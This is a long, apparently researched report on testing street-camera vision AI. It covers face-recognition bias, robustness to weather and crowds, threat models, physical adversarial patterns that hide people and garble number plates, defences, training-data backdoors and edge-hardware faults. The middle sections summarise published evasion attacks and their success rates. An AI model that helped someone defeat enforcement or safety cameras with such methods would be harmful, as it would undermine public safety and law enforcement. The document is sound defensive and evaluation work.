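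The photographs were also sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, unlike many images from street cameras. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to monitor the new service in use and to base its settings on other evidence as well.

A test result applies only to the software version tested. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the publication that upgrades had greatly reduced bias. If so, a police force that does not upgrade will keep making errors that newer versions would avoid.

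### The American benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known comparison of face recognition products. Its tests are far larger than the British ones. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a search of 858,098 visa-style portraits against 727,975 photographs from border crossings. The people fell into eight groups, based on two sexes and four regions of birth. Each product uses one threshold for everybody, because a system in service usually can't change its settings for each person.

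In NIST's examples, the false-match rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women, and the rate for West African women is about 19 times. These ratios depend partly on the size of each group in the database, which holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, but fewer than half as many West African women. If most false matches occur within a group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size would reduce the ratio for East Asian women to about 60 and raise the ratio for West African women to about 50. A raw ratio from one database can therefore be badly wrong for another.

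NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains why the two kinds of error need different remedies. Misses depend heavily on picture quality, so poor lighting can make them more common for people with dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can do the same for very tall or short people. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, mainly because faces resemble each other. An authority can therefore reduce misses by moving a camera or adding a light, but it generally needs a higher threshold, a shorter list or better software to reduce false matches.

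Suppliers advertise their rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of the latest one-to-many test. Such results help buyers choose between products, but they show little about how well a product will work on a street. In Mansfield's study, NeoFace put the right person first for every still photograph but missed the same volunteers on 11% of their passes. The photograph searches had no threshold, but only 13 of about 4,000 correct matches scored below 0.653, so the threshold explains little of the difference. Most of it must come from movement, distance, crowds and light.

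### Rain, crowds and heat

Tests of natural robustness measure how such conditions affect a system. The cheapest method adds rain, blur or darkness to existing images with software. This lets testers compare the same scene with and without the change, so any difference in the output comes from the change. But darkening a daytime picture doesn't reproduce the glare from headlights at night, or the way a camera's longer exposures blur moving cars. Testers can also put dirt or water on the lens, or wait for bad weather and record real traffic.

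Tests on real traffic give the most relevant evidence, but they need many cases because the vehicles differ as well as the weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 90%, testers need about 430 independent cases in each condition.

All five days of Mansfield's test were bright and sunny, so the results can't show how the system performs in rain or at night. The software was less accurate in crowds. It recognised volunteers on 91% of passes when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and on 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of their faces.

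The cameras failed in Cardiff, where the temperature reached 33 °C. Staff installed a single replacement camera without the usual tuning, and recognition fell markedly. The testers later found that faces in its video were smaller and turned further from the camera, and they restored the earlier performance by changing the settings and rerunning the video. In a real deployment, the police would have missed the people the system failed to recognise, and a test of the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

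### Counting the combinations

Bad conditions often occur together, and testers need to know which combinations they have tried. Situation coverage tracks these combinations in a grid. Each cell is one combination of conditions, and coverage is the share of possible cells that the tests have reached.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* applies the idea to cameras on cars. The researchers list things that degrade a camera's picture and give each a few states. A scratch on the lens, for example, can be absent, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They then combine the states, remove impossible combinations and write a requirement for each of the rest. They intended the combinations for writing requirements, but testers can use them equally well to record what they have tested.

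The researchers divide the causes into five types and make a separate grid for each:

| Type of cause | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | Misaligned lens, impure glass | 72 |
| Ageing | Worn electronics, loose mounting | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, dirt, knocks | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Connected equipment | Power faults, electrical interference | 24 |

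That makes 252 cells. One correct answer in a cell proves almost nothing, since it is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%. To show an error rate below 1% in every cell, testers would need about 300 correct answers with no errors in each, or 75,600 in all.

Separate grids also leave out combinations across types. Dirt on the lens is in the use grid and low light is in the environment grid, so no cell covers a dirty lens at night. Combining all five grids would include these combinations but create about 80 million cells. The researchers leave the choice of the most important combinations to future work and have not yet tested the method on a real system. A practical compromise is to test every pair of states at least once, which takes far fewer tests because each test covers many pairs. Testers can then add the larger combinations that are common or especially dangerous at the site.

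A street camera would need a different list of causes as well. The researchers leave out causes that only affect the frame rate or lose frames, because these don't alter the picture. But a camera that calculates speed by counting frames would overstate a car's speed if frames went missing unnoticed. The list should also include crowding and people's height, given the results from London.

The researchers list malicious attacks among the possible causes and treat them as either present or absent. That is too crude for testing, because an attacker can look for the conditions in which the camera is weakest.

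## Tests with deliberately hostile inputs

A hostile test measures how often a camera errs when someone is trying to fool it. This error rate can be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary traffic, and it depends on the attacker. Testers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access.

### Who would attack a street camera

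Motives for deceiving the system differ between the four uses. A driver can save money by defeating an enforcement camera, and a car thief or a person on a police watchlist can avoid arrest. Hardly anybody gains from evading detection at a pedestrian crossing, but a prankster might trigger the system to stop traffic when nobody is waiting to cross.

| Attacker | Aim | Knowledge of the model | Reach |
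|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoiding a fine or a stolen-car alert | A plate that the camera can't read, or reads as somebody else's | Usually none | Their own car |
| Person avoiding a face match | No alert | Usually none, though they can practise on public software | Their own face and clothes |
| Someone who wants false alerts or a disrupted junction | Alerts for innocent people, or green lights for nobody | Usually none | Anything in the camera's view |
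| Insider or supplier | Misses or alerts of their own choosing | Complete | The model, its training data and its thresholds |

How much the attacker knows about the model makes a great difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can test the attack on it first. A black-box attacker has no copy, so they usually develop the attack on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the real one. Many street cameras use detectors from public families such as YOLO, so a similar model is easy to find, but the supplier's own training makes the camera's model differ from the public one.

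Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, classify attacks by whether they enter through the data, the model or the input. They list eight kinds, including model extraction, which can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one. They write about cars, but a roadside camera can be attacked through the same three routes.

### What an attack can do

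A hostile input can cause evasion, where the system misses something that is there, or false triggering, where it reports something that isn't or reads one plate as another. With an enforcement camera, false triggering can send a fine to the wrong person.

An attacker can also try to slow the system down. The larger roadside computer in the Bengaluru design has no spare capacity when it serves 16 cameras. If a scene appeared to contain so many objects that each frame took twice as long to process, the computer would have to drop half the frames or fall steadily further behind. A crossing detector could then miss its half-second deadline even if every detection was correct.

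An insider who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a chosen pattern appears. A test on labelled images will almost certainly miss the backdoor, because none of the images contains the pattern. A digital fingerprint of the model file won't reveal it either if it was already there at approval. Buyers need records of where the training data came from and who could change them. Outsiders can also have some influence if a camera retrains on its own images, as in Bengaluru, because they can choose what to show it.

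The physical tests described below nearly all concern evasion. They give a buyer little evidence about slowed systems or tampered training data.

### Hiding from a person detector

In the best-known early experiment, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*) used a printed square about 40 cm wide. They designed its pattern to hide the person holding it from YOLOv2, a detector they had a full copy of. They first tested the pattern by adding it digitally to photographs of pedestrians. Of every 100 people the detector had found in the original photographs, it still found 26 with the best pattern and 87 with a square of random noise. Covering part of the body therefore explains only about 13 of the 74 lost detections.

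Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy of the pattern. It seemed to work well when they held it in the right place, but the researchers didn't count how often it worked. The pattern transferred poorly to detectors of a very different design.

Later researchers moved from cardboard to clothing and measured the results of physical tests, usually as an attack success rate, the share of images in which the attack works. For the clothes in *AdvTiles* (2026), this rate was above 90% at most viewing angles. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, and an older hostile design worked only at some angles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success for printed patches on volunteers at several distances and at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side.

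A success rate per image doesn't show how long a person stays hidden. If a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames, the system needs only one detection, and frames are independent, the wearer stays hidden for 12 frames, about half a second, in 28% of cases, and for two seconds in only 0.5%. But real frames are not independent. When the wearer stands still at the kerb, the camera sees nearly the same view every time, so a pattern that works once may work for the whole wait. If the wearer walks past and turns, the camera sees many views, and the pattern has to work in all of them.

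The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) asks researchers to report how long an attack lasts and to evaluate the whole surveillance pipeline, not just the detector. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They designed shirts, trousers and hats to work throughout a walking video, and report that the printed clothes reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors.

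### Plates and faces

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a printed border that surrounds a number plate without covering any of it. They targeted fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, and had a full copy of it. They photographed one car with one plate from many distances and angles, in sunlight, at dusk and at night.

The border cut the number of correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun. When the researchers inserted the same border digitally into photographs, it cut correct readings by 72.5%, so the digital test overstated the physical effect. They designed a different border to make the software read a particular false number, two characters different from the true one, and it succeeded in 14% of the physical images. If the camera combined several readings by vote, as Charran and Dubey's unit does, this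 border would be an unreliable way to frame another driver unless the successes came close together.

At night with a camera flash, the border designed to prevent reading increased correct readings by 35%. The plate reflected the flash and the printed border didn't, so the plate stood out, and the researchers think the border helped the software locate it. Many enforcement cameras use an infrared flash, which the researchers did not test. Kalidasu and Ganapathy also did not try the border on commercial plate readers, to avoid enabling real harm. The results therefore show what someone could do with a copy of this model, but not how often the border would work against police cameras.

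The evidence on face recognition is more limited. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a pattern developed on one public model that also fooled another, but the physical test involved only ten people indoors and no commercial system. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues degraded the performance of every face-recognition model they tried in simulation, and they call their results with real people "promising". *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) comes closest to testing products. It tested patterns shown on a phone screen against commercial face-recognition services and a real camera, and reports that the patterns evaded recognition better than earlier attacks did.

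None of these results gives a rate for a police watchlist on a crowded street. A tester would also need a baseline, because the NeoFace software in Mansfield's study missed volunteers on 11% of passes when nobody was trying to hide. The tester could attribute misses to an attack only if the miss rate rose clearly above that figure.

### Trying the attacks on products

Researchers have tested products more thoroughly in cars than at the roadside. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sign-recognition systems of four car models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS 2025, a computer security conference. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from these systems, prepared each on two public models, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise.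 They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations three times, on sunny afternoons at 5 mph.

Twenty-eight of the 30 had no effect. The other two fooled one car's stop-sign recognition every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attackers had not used to prepare the attacks. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while one with a rate of 18.9% fooled a car in all three runs.

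With only three runs, an attack that works 60% of the time would fail every time in about 6% of cases, so some of the 28 might have worked with more attempts. The overall result is still hard to reconcile with a success rate of about one half.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that cars can keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. Three of the four cars detected a sign for one second and still had it stored a minute after the researchers hid it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once. When the researchers allowed for this, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even for attackers with a copy of the model.

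Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had memory. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably matter at least as much.

The 6.7% doesn't apply to roadside cameras, which use different models and film different scenes. But a roadside tracker can create the same imbalance. Requiring several detections before the system acts, as Pai's taxiing aircraft does, makes evasion easier and false triggering harder than registering a pedestrian after one detection. It makes sense to accept one detection at a crossing and to require several for a fine.

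### Attackers who know the defence

Some defences search an image for suspicious patches and remove them. Others limit unusually strong signals inside the model. In adversarial training, developers train the model on hostile images paired with the right answers.

Almost any defence looks good against attacks designed before it existed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading this can be in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They tested a common detector, Faster R-CNN, with each of nine defences, using film of two actors turning on the spot in printed patterned shirts and trousers. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no confident and reasonably accurate box around the person. The published percentages fit a count of 128 frames, which is plenty for these two actors but gives little evidence about people of other shapes and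 sizes.

Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector did so in 96% of frames, but they fooled the adversarially trained detector in only 5.5%. When the researchers designed new clothes against the trained detector, the new clothes fooled it in 77% of frames. A supplier that tested the trained detector with only the original clothes could truthfully advertise that it resisted about 95% of attacks.

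Zhang and colleagues then designed one set of clothes to fool three detectors at once: the undefended one, the adversarially trained one and one that limited strong internal signals. The clothes fooled each of the nine defences in at least 65% of frames, including defences they were not designed to fool. The table gives results for five of the nine.

| Defence | Average precision on harmless patterns, simulated | Frames fooled by clothes made against the undefended detector | Frames fooled by clothes made against three detectors |
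|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 93.7% | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Smoothing busy areas (LGS) | 89.2% | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Filtering suspicious areas (IDBD) | 88.3% | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 48.5% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Finding patches and painting over them (Jedi) | 88.7% | 78.9% | 87.5% |

Simulation ranked these defences differently from filmed tests. Against clothes designed to fool the undefended detector, LGS and IDBD were almost useless in simulation, with an average precision below 2%, but they stopped about three-quarters of the attacks on film. Jedi did best in simulation against the clothes designed to fool three detectors, but came fifth on film. Digital tests are useful for discarding weak ideas cheaply, but a buyer needs results from physical tests.

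Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. They too found that many defences can fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Four held up better. PAD relies on a large and complicated model and DIFFender includes random steps, both of which make an attack harder to calculate. Jedi and Zmask look for properties that patches generally share, so a patch designed to avoid these properties loses much of its effect. These results are only moderately reassuring, because a better method of calculating attacks may succeed where theirs failed, and Zhang and colleagues' clothes defeated Jedi in most frames although nobody had designed them against it. A certified bound holds however the attack is calculated, but only for changes within its stated limit.

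Security engineers assume that an attacker knows the defence, because designs leak, staff change jobs and products end up on the second-hand market. Street cameras also stand in public, and a thief who extracts the model from one may have the model for every camera of that type. A test report should therefore state what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, and whether they designed the attack after seeing the defence.

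### What defences cost

Adversarial training does not increase the time a camera needs to process each image, which suits a small roadside computer. However, training takes much longer, and the resulting model is often less accurate on ordinary images. A model trained to ignore small changes in an image may also ignore small details that would have helped it classify the image correctly. In the VNN-COMP competition, for example, the classifier trained to withstand changes of eight grey levels was much less accurate on ordinary images than the one trained to withstand changes of two.

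There is no standard figure for how much adversarial training affects a detector's ordinary performance. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the adversarially trained detector was better than the undefended one at finding people in harmless patterned clothes, though the two may have differed in other ways. On film it did worse as people moved further away, probably because this kind of training weakens the detection of small objects. That would matter at a wide junction, where a child on the far side may be only a few dozen pixels high. A buyer should ask for ordinary recall with and without the defence, separately for near and distant people.

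Defences that remove patches can do more damage. In the same simulation, SAC lowered average precision on clothes with harmless patterns from 88.5% to 48.5%, presumably because it misclassified the patterns as attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' physical test, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. On a real street, such a defence could cause the vision system at a crossing to miss a pedestrian who happened to be wearing a bright floral dress.

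Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, scored 30 defences on four practical needs: speed, ability to cope with new attacks, clarity to human operators, and low computing requirements. Each defence gets between 0 and 1 point for each need, and its final score is the average multiplied by five. Half of the defences score 4 or more, but the review concludes that only a minority are close to ready for use.

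The scores rest on figures from the original papers and on the reviewers' judgement, so they can be badly wrong. The only defence with a perfect score appears to be PAD, which the review lists at 11 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image, some 2,700 times as long. In that time, a camera running at 25 frames a second records 750 more images. SAC scores 4, although in Zhang and colleagues' physical test it was no better than no defence. The scoring also leaves out any loss of accuracy on ordinary images, which would affect a street camera every day, whether or not anybody attacked it.

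The four needs are still a good checklist for a buyer, as long as the supplier measures them on the camera's own computer.

### Do real attackers do this?

Sceptics point out that there are easier ways to defeat a camera than using an optimised pattern. A driver can cover a number plate or fit a copy of somebody else's. A person can wear a hood and look down, and a vandal can cut a cable. None of this takes knowledge of machine learning, and a model that resisted every optimised pattern still couldn't read a covered plate.

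The sceptics also have some evidence about how real attackers behave. Researchers usually optimise an attack using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify a single real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects intruders on computer networks, and argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

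*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real attacks. In some, academics had fooled a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers usually attack a model on its own, while a real attacker faces the whole system around it. Wang and colleagues' results with cars support this objection.

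People who consider hostile tests indispensable argue that enforcement cameras and watchlists exist because of people who would rather not be caught. Thys and colleagues contrast security cameras with systems that detect falls among elderly people, who have no reason to fool them. Average figures hide the effect of evasion. Suppose a camera reads 93% of plates, and one driver in 1,000 uses a plate border that halves the chance of a correct reading. The overall rate stays at about 93%, but if a quarter of the drivers of wanted cars use the border, the rate for wanted cars falls to about 81%.

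Supporters of these tests can also argue that a lack of known cases is weak evidence, because successful evasion triggers no alert and usually no complaint, so investigators are unlikely to hear of it. Evidence from computer networks may not apply to cameras either. A network intruder has to disguise a malicious program without breaking it, a constraint that doesn't apply to someone who wears a printed shirt to evade a camera.

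Not every attacker has to calculate a pattern, since one person can design one and sell it to thousands. Designing one is also getting cheaper. Kalidasu and Ganapathy spent less than $100 and had commercial AI tools from 2025 write all their code. They argue that their plate border is legal in Texas, whereas a covered plate is illegal and any police officer can see it.

Sceptics can argue that measures cheaper than a robust model would solve much of this problem. A legislature can ban borders around plates. A person who checks each fine will notice if the software's reading differs from the plate in the picture, which stops most false triggering. This check doesn't prevent evasion, because a missed plate never reaches the reviewer. A separate sensor in the road can count vehicles and show how many the camera failed to read.

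*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it is unclear how the usual laboratory threat model applies to vision systems in service. The sceptics are right that testers should begin with what people already do, such as covering, dirtying or copying plates, wearing hoods, and holding objects in front of the lens. These tests are cheap, and a camera that fails them needs no further hostile testing. But people have an obvious motive to attack systems used for fines, stolen-car alerts and watchlists, and the tools are getting cheaper, so the lack of known cases is a poor reason to skip optimised attacks altogether. When operators watch sampled video to count misses, they could also gather better evidence of such attacks by recording whether each missed person or plate carried an unusual pattern.

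The sceptics' case is much stronger at a crossing that only detects waiting pedestrians, because anyone who wants to stop the traffic for no reason can press the button.

### Arguing that attacks are irrelevant

A developer may sometimes be able to omit these tests. The assurance method that Schnitzer and colleagues published in 2024 separates robustness to natural changes, such as rain or a dusty lens, from robustness to attack. For natural changes, the developer must measure performance under each listed condition and meet a threshold. For attacks, the developer may instead argue in writing that robustness is not relevant to the use, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of application must approve the argument.

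Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of software that finds the track for a driverless regional train. The risk analysis had rated the likelihood of someone creating hostile images to take control of the train as negligible. They add that even academics question the benefit of testing with such images. They therefore restrict the evidence to natural changes.

This option is sensible in principle, because money spent testing an implausible attack can't be spent on tests in fog. But the approval is weaker than it looks, because the method doesn't require the team to include a security expert or to be independent of the developer. By contrast, the same paper suggests that a set number of independent experts approve doubtful choices in model design. Likelihood is also harder to judge for an attack than for fog, since weather records go back decades, while an attacker can change plans after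 reading about a new method.

For a street camera, the argument should name each attacker in the threat model and explain why they have no motive, no access or an easier alternative. A supplier could probably make this argument honestly about clothing optimised to fool the camera at a pedestrian crossing, particularly if a push button backs up the camera. An honest argument would be very hard to make for a camera that issues fines, because every speeding driver has a motive. If the system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the supplier would also have to reconcile the argument with Article 15, which lists hostile inputs among the threats to address.

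The approval should lapse when the use changes. A council might install a camera to count waiting pedestrians, who have no reason to avoid being counted, and two years later let the police search the same video for suspects.

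## Tests on the edge device itself

Researchers ran most of the detectors described so far on powerful computers indoors. A street camera runs a compressed copy of its model on a small computer in a sealed box, which gets hot, shakes in the wind and collects dirt. Laboratory results apply to the camera only if someone has checked that these differences don't change its detections or make them too late.

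### The same detectors on two computers

*Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, the 2022 paper that called for edge vision to be "assuredly correct and performant", compared detectors on a desktop computer, used in place of a server, and a Jetson TX2, a small computer for edge devices. Robert Canady and four colleagues at Vanderbilt University named three challenges: small computers can't run the largest models, a model's speed and energy use vary between devices, and inputs crafted by an attacker can make a model produce errors.

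They worked mainly on the third. They digitally altered photographs from a public collection so that models would miss objects, detect false ones, mislabel them or make any error at all. No pixel value changed by more than 32 grey levels out of 255. The first version of their defence added the altered images to the training set. The second briefly retrained finished models, randomly replacing ordinary images with altered ones.

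The researchers scored the detectors by mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over all object types. On attacked images, the first version of the defence raised the score of a large detector, YOLOv3, by up to 17 points, but raised the score of the smaller YOLOv3-tiny by only 1 or 2. The second version raised YOLOv3's score by more than 25 points in some cases. The defence therefore helped least with the kind of model that best suits a roadside computer. The researchers prepared the attacked images in advance, using ordinary detectors, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

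The models' scores on the Jetson were similar to those on the desktop, but they ran more slowly, taking 50 to 350 milliseconds per image instead of 10 to 80. At 350 milliseconds, a camera analyses fewer than three images a second. When the researchers added blur like that from a camera shaking in the wind, YOLOv3-tiny scored zero, with or without the defence.

Canady's later dissertation, *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Approaches for Edge-based Applications* (2024), still found many open problems where the three challenges meet. GuardAI, an EU-funded project running from October 2024 to September 2027, is working on the same combination. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first results. One is a defence that cleans an image before it reaches the model and is up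 to 60 times faster than the standard method. Under strong attacks, accuracy was 74.3% with this defence, compared with 55.7% with the standard method. A GuardAI flyer (2025) lists surveillance for public safety among the uses, but the planned trials involve drones, connected cars and 5G networks, not fixed cameras.

### Fewer bits for each number

Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, often eight, which allow only 256 values. If a layer's numbers run from −1 to 1, the allowed values are about 0.008 apart, and the software rounds each number to the nearest one. Pruning, another way to shrink a model, removes connections that seem to matter little.

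*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) compared five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on a desktop graphics card. The table gives the mean average precision of three of them. The scores with noise are calculated from the percentage losses that the paper reports.

| Detector | Score, 32-bit | Score, 8-bit | With light noise, 32-bit | With light noise, 8-bit | Time per image, 16-bit | Time per image, 8-bit |
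|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40.5 | 33.3 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 2.2 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Medium | 52.3 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 40.2 | 6.3 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Largest | 55.1 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 45.5 | 18.2 ms | 18.4 ms |

The smallest detector, the most likely choice for a street camera, lost the most accuracy. Noise matters because cameras produce more of it at night. Karimov and colleagues describe the 8-bit versions as the fastest, but in their figures the 16-bit versions were faster at all five sizes and had almost the same accuracy as the 32-bit ones, so the only reason to use 8 bits on that card was to save memory.

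*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on four image collections with 23 simulated faults, such as haze and a dirty lens. Reducing precision from 32 to 8 bits made the models less sensitive to the faults in 60 of 104 comparisons and more sensitive in 44, a split that could easily be chance. On a Jetson Orin NX, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of 104 measurements. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that reducing precision to 4 bits barely changed accuracy on familiar images, but one model lost more than four points on sketches, which were unlike its training images.

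Quantisation can also weaken a defence against attack. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, started with an adversarially trained classifier that was right on 78.3% of ordinary images and 74.5% of attacked ones. Quantising it after training reduced these figures to 65.3% and 62.9%. Both fell by similar amounts, so the model became less accurate in general rather than especially easy to fool. Quantising during training reduced accuracy less, to 71.8% and 68.6%.

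Quantisation also does not protect an undefended model from printed patterns. In one experiment by Guesmi and colleagues, patches that fooled 32-bit models in 84 to 96% of cases still fooled the 8-bit versions in 42 to 84%. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) found that quantised models had looked robust in earlier studies partly because those studies used attacks poorly suited to them.

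The supplier should repeat the labelled and hostile tests with the exact compressed file that the camera will run. Neither the original model's results nor average results for other models can show how compression affected this one.

### The same file on different chips

Even the same model file can give different answers on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran an image classifier on several processors and compared their answers on the same 1,000 images. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of processors agreed on all 1,000. With eight-bit numbers, pairs that used the same low-level arithmetic routines agreed on all 1,000, while the other pairs agreed on 958 to 965. The eight-bit multiplications and additions are exact whichever routines are used, but different routines round differently when they scale the results back to eight bits.

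Accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers became right as became wrong, so an average score would not reveal the difference. The classifier chose among 1,000 kinds of object, so a plate reader looking at clear characters may well change its answer less often. Even so, type approval should name the chip and the supporting software as well as a digital fingerprint of the model file, since some answers can differ even when the file is identical.

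Some failures are much larger. One accelerator chip ignored the scaling values in the quantised file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without an error message. In another case, the software reported that the graphics processor was available but used the main processor without warning, which took 11.8 milliseconds per image instead of 0.4.

The supplier can catch all of this inexpensively by storing a few thousand images with the approved unit's outputs, running the images on every new type of device and comparing the outputs one by one.

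Whether an 8-bit model runs faster than a 32-bit one also depends on the chip. In Shin's tests, the 8-bit model ran about twice as fast on two processors with special instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, but 1.7 times slower on two processors without them.

### Heat and missing frames

A processor that gets too hot slows itself down, which engineers call throttling. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model that describes images began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes, and its output fell by about 24%. A ten-minute demonstration would not have shown this. When a separate accelerator chip ran the model, nothing slowed down.

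A longer test can also miss thermal throttling if the room is cool. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports a 30-minute run at 21 °C in which an older Raspberry Pi stayed 27 °C below its throttling point. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) cites a test in which a Jetson in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C throttled under an artificial maximum load, but not when running a YOLO detector, which drew about half the power. Testers should therefore run the camera's real software for several hours in its closed housing, at the highest temperature the supplier claims, with a lamp to imitate the sun.

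Slower processing can also make a measurement wrong. Charran and Dubey's unit times cars by counting frames. If it analysed 24% fewer frames but still assumed 30 a second, it would count 164 frames instead of 216 for the car in the earlier example and report 66 km/h instead of 50. Having the camera timestamp each frame and calculating speed from the timestamps would prevent this error. Testers can check the calculation by deliberately dropping frames. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) recommends dropped-frame counters and temperature logs for tracing such faults in the field.

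### Dirt, movement and memory

In Hasan and Peng's simulations, poor focus on distant parts of the scene nearly doubled the average counting error, and lens flare increased it by about two-thirds. Simulated dirt may differ from the real kind, so a better test is to leave a unit outside for a season, then film the same scene before and after cleaning the lens.

Small camera movements matter when the software relies on fixed positions in the image. If a camera mounted 3.7 metres up is aimed at a stop line 20 metres away, and its bracket slips so that it tips upward by half a degree, the software will place the line about a metre too far down the road. Depending on their direction of travel, cars that stopped correctly may then appear to have crossed the line, or cars that crossed it may appear to have stopped correctly. Testers can tilt the camera by known amounts and check whether the software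 detects the change. They can also shake it at the frequencies at which the pole sways.

Memory faults are rarer and harder to see. Radiation or a failing chip can flip a single bit in a stored number. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the worst bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can corrupt every later calculation. Quantising the model to 8-bit integers limits the damage, because the worst flip changes a value by 128 steps, for example from 5 to −123. Engineers test the effect of such faults by flipping random bits in a copy of the model and counting how many answers change. In service, the camera can recalculate the fingerprint of the model in memory every hour and reload the file if the fingerprint has changed.

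Checking processing times probably won't reveal faults like these. In *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), injected faults changed the slowest processing times of several YOLO detectors by only about a millisecond.

### A timing budget

The example requirement for a crossing allows half a second to detect a person who enters the waiting area. The illustrative times below assume that the camera reports a person only after three detections, and that the detector normally takes 50 milliseconds per image but sometimes takes 120.

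| Stage | Typical time | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting until the detector is free | 25 ms | 120 ms |
| Exposing and reading the image | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Resizing the image | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| First detection | 50 ms | 120 ms |
| Two more detections | 100 ms | 240 ms |
| Tracking | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Message to the signal controller | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| Total | 220 ms | 610 ms |

Slow detection accounts for 480 of the 610 milliseconds because the detection time is counted four times, once while the person waits for the detector and once for each of the three detections.

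If one wait in 200 is a slow case, the average rises only from 220 to 222 milliseconds, but the camera detects five people in every thousand too late. That is five times the allowed number of misses, even if the camera never fails to recognise anybody. Charran and Dubey's 35 milliseconds from frame to record was a median, so half the records took longer, and the figure doesn't show how much longer.

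*Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance*, by Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, explains that manufacturers design general-purpose computers to be fast on average, not to limit the longest delay. Delays in different processing stages also tend to coincide, because heat or a crowded scene can slow several stages at once. Testers who time each stage separately can miss this.

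A chip's advertised speed may omit much of the delay. On one accelerator in Shin's study, a detector took 9 milliseconds to calculate its results and another 22 to move them to the main processor.

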